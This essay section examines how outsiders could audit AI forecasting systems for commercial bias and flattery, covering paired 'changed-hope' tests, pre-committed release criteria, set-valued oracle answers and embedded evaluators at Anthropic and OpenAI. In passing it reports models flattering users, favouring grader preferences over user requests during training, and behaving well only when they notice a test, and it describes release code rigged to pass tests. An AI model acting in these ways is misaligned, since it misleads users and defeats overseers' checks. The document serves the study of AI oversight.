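The changed-hope test is fast because nobody has to wait for outcomes. If a predictor's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 90 pairs of answers are enough for a consistent 1.5-point shift to reach two standard errors. Detecting a bias of that size from outcomes would take about 4,000 forecasts.

Testers should try the finished product as well as the bare predictor. If the predictor gives 62% every time but the customer sees 74%, the fault is in the release code. If the number stays at 62% but one customer reads "a good chance" and another reads "far from certain", the fault is in the wording. Testers also need to count withheld answers, since a guardrail could block unwelcome forecasts. Some test accounts should have months of earlier conversations, because a system may infer from them what the user hopes for.

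A predictor that tells everyone 74% would pass this test. So would one that never changes its forecast, unless the testers also add real evidence, such as news that the governing party now supports the bill. The test can't detect a bias that affects all askers equally, such as one from a dataset full of success stories or from an owner's pressure on forecasts about his own companies. Detecting those biases requires comparing forecasts with known outcomes, subject by subject. A failed test doesn't identify the cause, because a model can defer to users out of a general tendency to accept what people tell it, without any influence from engagement incentives.

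### Records an inspector could read

Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for releasing answers and rule out adversarially curated datasets. An auditor would need records to check either requirement, and most companies would have to start keeping them.

Criteria for choosing a checkpoint provide little assurance unless the company writes them before it sees the candidates, because it could otherwise pick the most popular version and then look for a test on which that version did well. For example, the company might commit to keeping the checkpoint with the lowest Brier score on 5,000 named questions, provided that its average changed-hope shift is below 0.05. A company that wants to keep the criteria secret until launch can publish a cryptographic hash of the document, which is a short code that changes if even one word is altered. Anyone can later recompute the hash from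 the document to check that the company hasn't changed it.

A log of everything that reached training would have shown that users' thumbs-up clicks were entering GPT-4o's rewards. An inspector can check such a log by picking a few hundred training records at random and tracing each to its origin. The log should also list sources that the company considered and rejected, because data it chose not to buy, such as records of café closures, leaves no trace in the training set.

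The person who approves a release should work outside the product team and have no bonus tied to usage. Outsiders could check both conditions in sign-off records and employment contracts. The staff who tried GPT-4o by hand before its launch had doubts about the model but no power to stop the launch.

Managers will sometimes have a good reason to override the criteria, and if they publish their reasons each time, outsiders can look for a pattern. Suppose a company overrides its criteria ten times, and eight of the overrides favor the version that users liked better. If popularity played no part and each override was equally likely to go either way, eight or more would favor the more popular version about 5% of the time.

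Funders' contracts should be public too, including their payment schedules and any right to stop paying. LawZero has not yet published these terms for its government funding.

### Breaking ties without discretion

Even good criteria can leave several acceptable answers, and someone then has to choose. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, investors withhold funding and 10% turns out to be right, but an answer of 90% would also have turned out to be right. So would 80%, though that answer is unstable. All three are honest, so the choice between them determines her chance of success for reasons unrelated to her question, such as a company's desire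 to keep founders happy, which would lead it to choose 90%.

Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities instead of one. The oracle has to report the smallest set C that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the chance of the event if the oracle announces C′. The set then contains exactly the chances that could result when people read it and act on any part of it. A mathematical result called the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the set contains only the ordinary estimate.

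To build the set, the oracle starts with the chance of the event if it gives no answer. It then includes the chance that would result from announcing that number, and repeats this step with each new number. Suppose a café has a 40% chance of survival if the oracle gives no answer, and publishing a forecast of p changes this to 0.2 + 0.6p because suppliers read it. Announcing 40% would produce 44%, announcing 44% would produce 46.4%, and the sequence approaches 50%. In a version that allows only intervals, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the answer is "40% to 50%".

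The rule doesn't favor high or low numbers. If the founder asks about failure instead of success, she gets the mirror image of the same set. Heitzig proposes the rule for a step that LawZero's design currently leaves to audited human judgement.

The company would still have some discretion in choosing the rule. For a bank that lends only to cafés with forecasts above 50%, the smallest set contains just 30%, because the bank doesn't lend without a forecast. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed variant that includes every self-fulfilling number, which here means both 30% and 70%. A sales team would surely prefer the variant. But the company would have to choose one rule in advance for all its customers, and an inspector can check that single choice far more easily than thousands of separate ones.

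The method also relies on the predictor's own estimates of how people would react, so if those are slanted, the set will be too. And sets are harder for an auditor to score against outcomes than single probabilities.

The same principle could apply to checkpoints. If ten checkpoints are equally accurate, the company could choose one by lottery in front of a witness instead of keeping the one that users like best. On average, a lottery doesn't bias the choice toward agreeable checkpoints, however many times the company repeats it.

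### The evaluators who moved in

In late 2026, a few outsiders gained access to some of the records needed for such checks. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's promise followed new details of its models' attack on Hugging Face.

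Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine.

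EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. The article doesn't mention any right for Anthropic to delay a report.

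A METR report from November shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers move faster.

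For this report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The work began in August, so the narrower October terms may not have applied. But METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September already included time to fix problems before they are made public. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that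 a model flatters its users, because people would go on relying on the flattery in the meantime.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

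Transluce will have six weeks for its embedded assessment at OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints to the committee directly. This gives the committee, which can halt a release, information that doesn't go through management.

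### Is flattery in scope?

None of the published plans for these evaluations mentions commercial influence on answers. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR's published work on Anthropic so far covers the acceleration of AI research and the company's reports about severe risks.

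An evaluator could still come across the problem. Bengio and colleagues treat sycophancy as an example of misalignment, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. If the grader is a model of users' ratings, this closely resembles the GPT-4o failure. But an evaluator looking for rogue behavior has little reason to ask whether the product team chose a checkpoint because users came back to it more often.

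The access is also poorly suited to finding commercial pressure. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack" and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Outsiders learned about the pressure behind GPT-4o largely from employees who spoke to journalists, and about the strain on Google's search team from old emails, so an assessor who sees model weights and test results but no messages could miss both.

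### Auditors who depend on the company

The most basic objection is that these evaluators need the company's permission to work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

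The social ties haven't kept METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, whereas a court backed the monitors at the banks that settled in 2003. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to suggest by mid-December 2026 how governments could help with such evaluators' funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer much of Gyges's criticism.

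In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. She would rather companies published the evidence. Her objection has much less force for a predictor's forecasts, because the Brier score is a settled measure and anyone can check a claim such as "62% of these events happened." Companies could start publishing forecasts, outcomes and changed-hope results now, before there are settled methods for measuring AI risk.

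### Systems that recognize a test

These checks wouldn't work on a system that behaves well only when it notices a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons why testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. A predictor trained without any reward for the effects of its answers should have no incentive to behave differently when tested, but testers can't rely on this if they doubt that the system was trained that way.

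People can also rig a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. A company could similarly add a line of release code that returns the neutral forecast whenever a question looks like half of a pair.

Testers can make this harder by sending the two halves from different accounts, days apart, with different wording. A better method is to take a thousand real conversations, change only the stated hope, and run them again inside the company. These would look like ordinary use because almost everything in them is real. But this would reduce customers' privacy, since someone would have to handle their questions, and the testers would again need the company's cooperation.

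### Rules that delay a fix

Strict release rules can also keep a bad model in use. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the same Sunday it recognized the model's behavior was a problem. If the change had needed a committee's approval and a month of calibration tests, hundreds of millions of people would have had the flattering version for another month.

The rules could let engineers return to an approved version immediately and explain why afterward, while any new version goes through the full process. But a company could use this exception to withdraw a franker model that users dislike. The published reasons for a reversal would therefore matter more than usual, as would a deadline by which someone outside the product team must confirm the reversal or undo it.

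Criteria written in advance can also be wrong. OpenAI's launch process in April 2025 contained no test for sycophancy, so following it exactly would not have changed the outcome. A company has to be able to revise its criteria, but it can do so between rounds of candidates and date each revision.

### What would stay out of sight

Even an evaluator with full access would miss some kinds of pressure. If a predictor's five-year survival forecasts were 8 points too high for every café, it would still pass the changed-hope test, and testers couldn't detect the bias from outcomes until five years had passed. They could test six-month forecasts instead, but those may be accurate even if the five-year forecasts are too high.

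If one AI company sold a guardrail privately to another, outsiders could not test it unless the contract allowed it, and they might never learn what threshold the buyer had chosen.

An inspector can read the prior and the list of rejected sources, but can't easily tell an honest scientific judgement from one made to please a funder. Conversations outside the office leave no record. There is also no record when an engineer never proposes a calibration study because she expects her manager to dislike the result, or when a research director drops an awkward project before writing it down.
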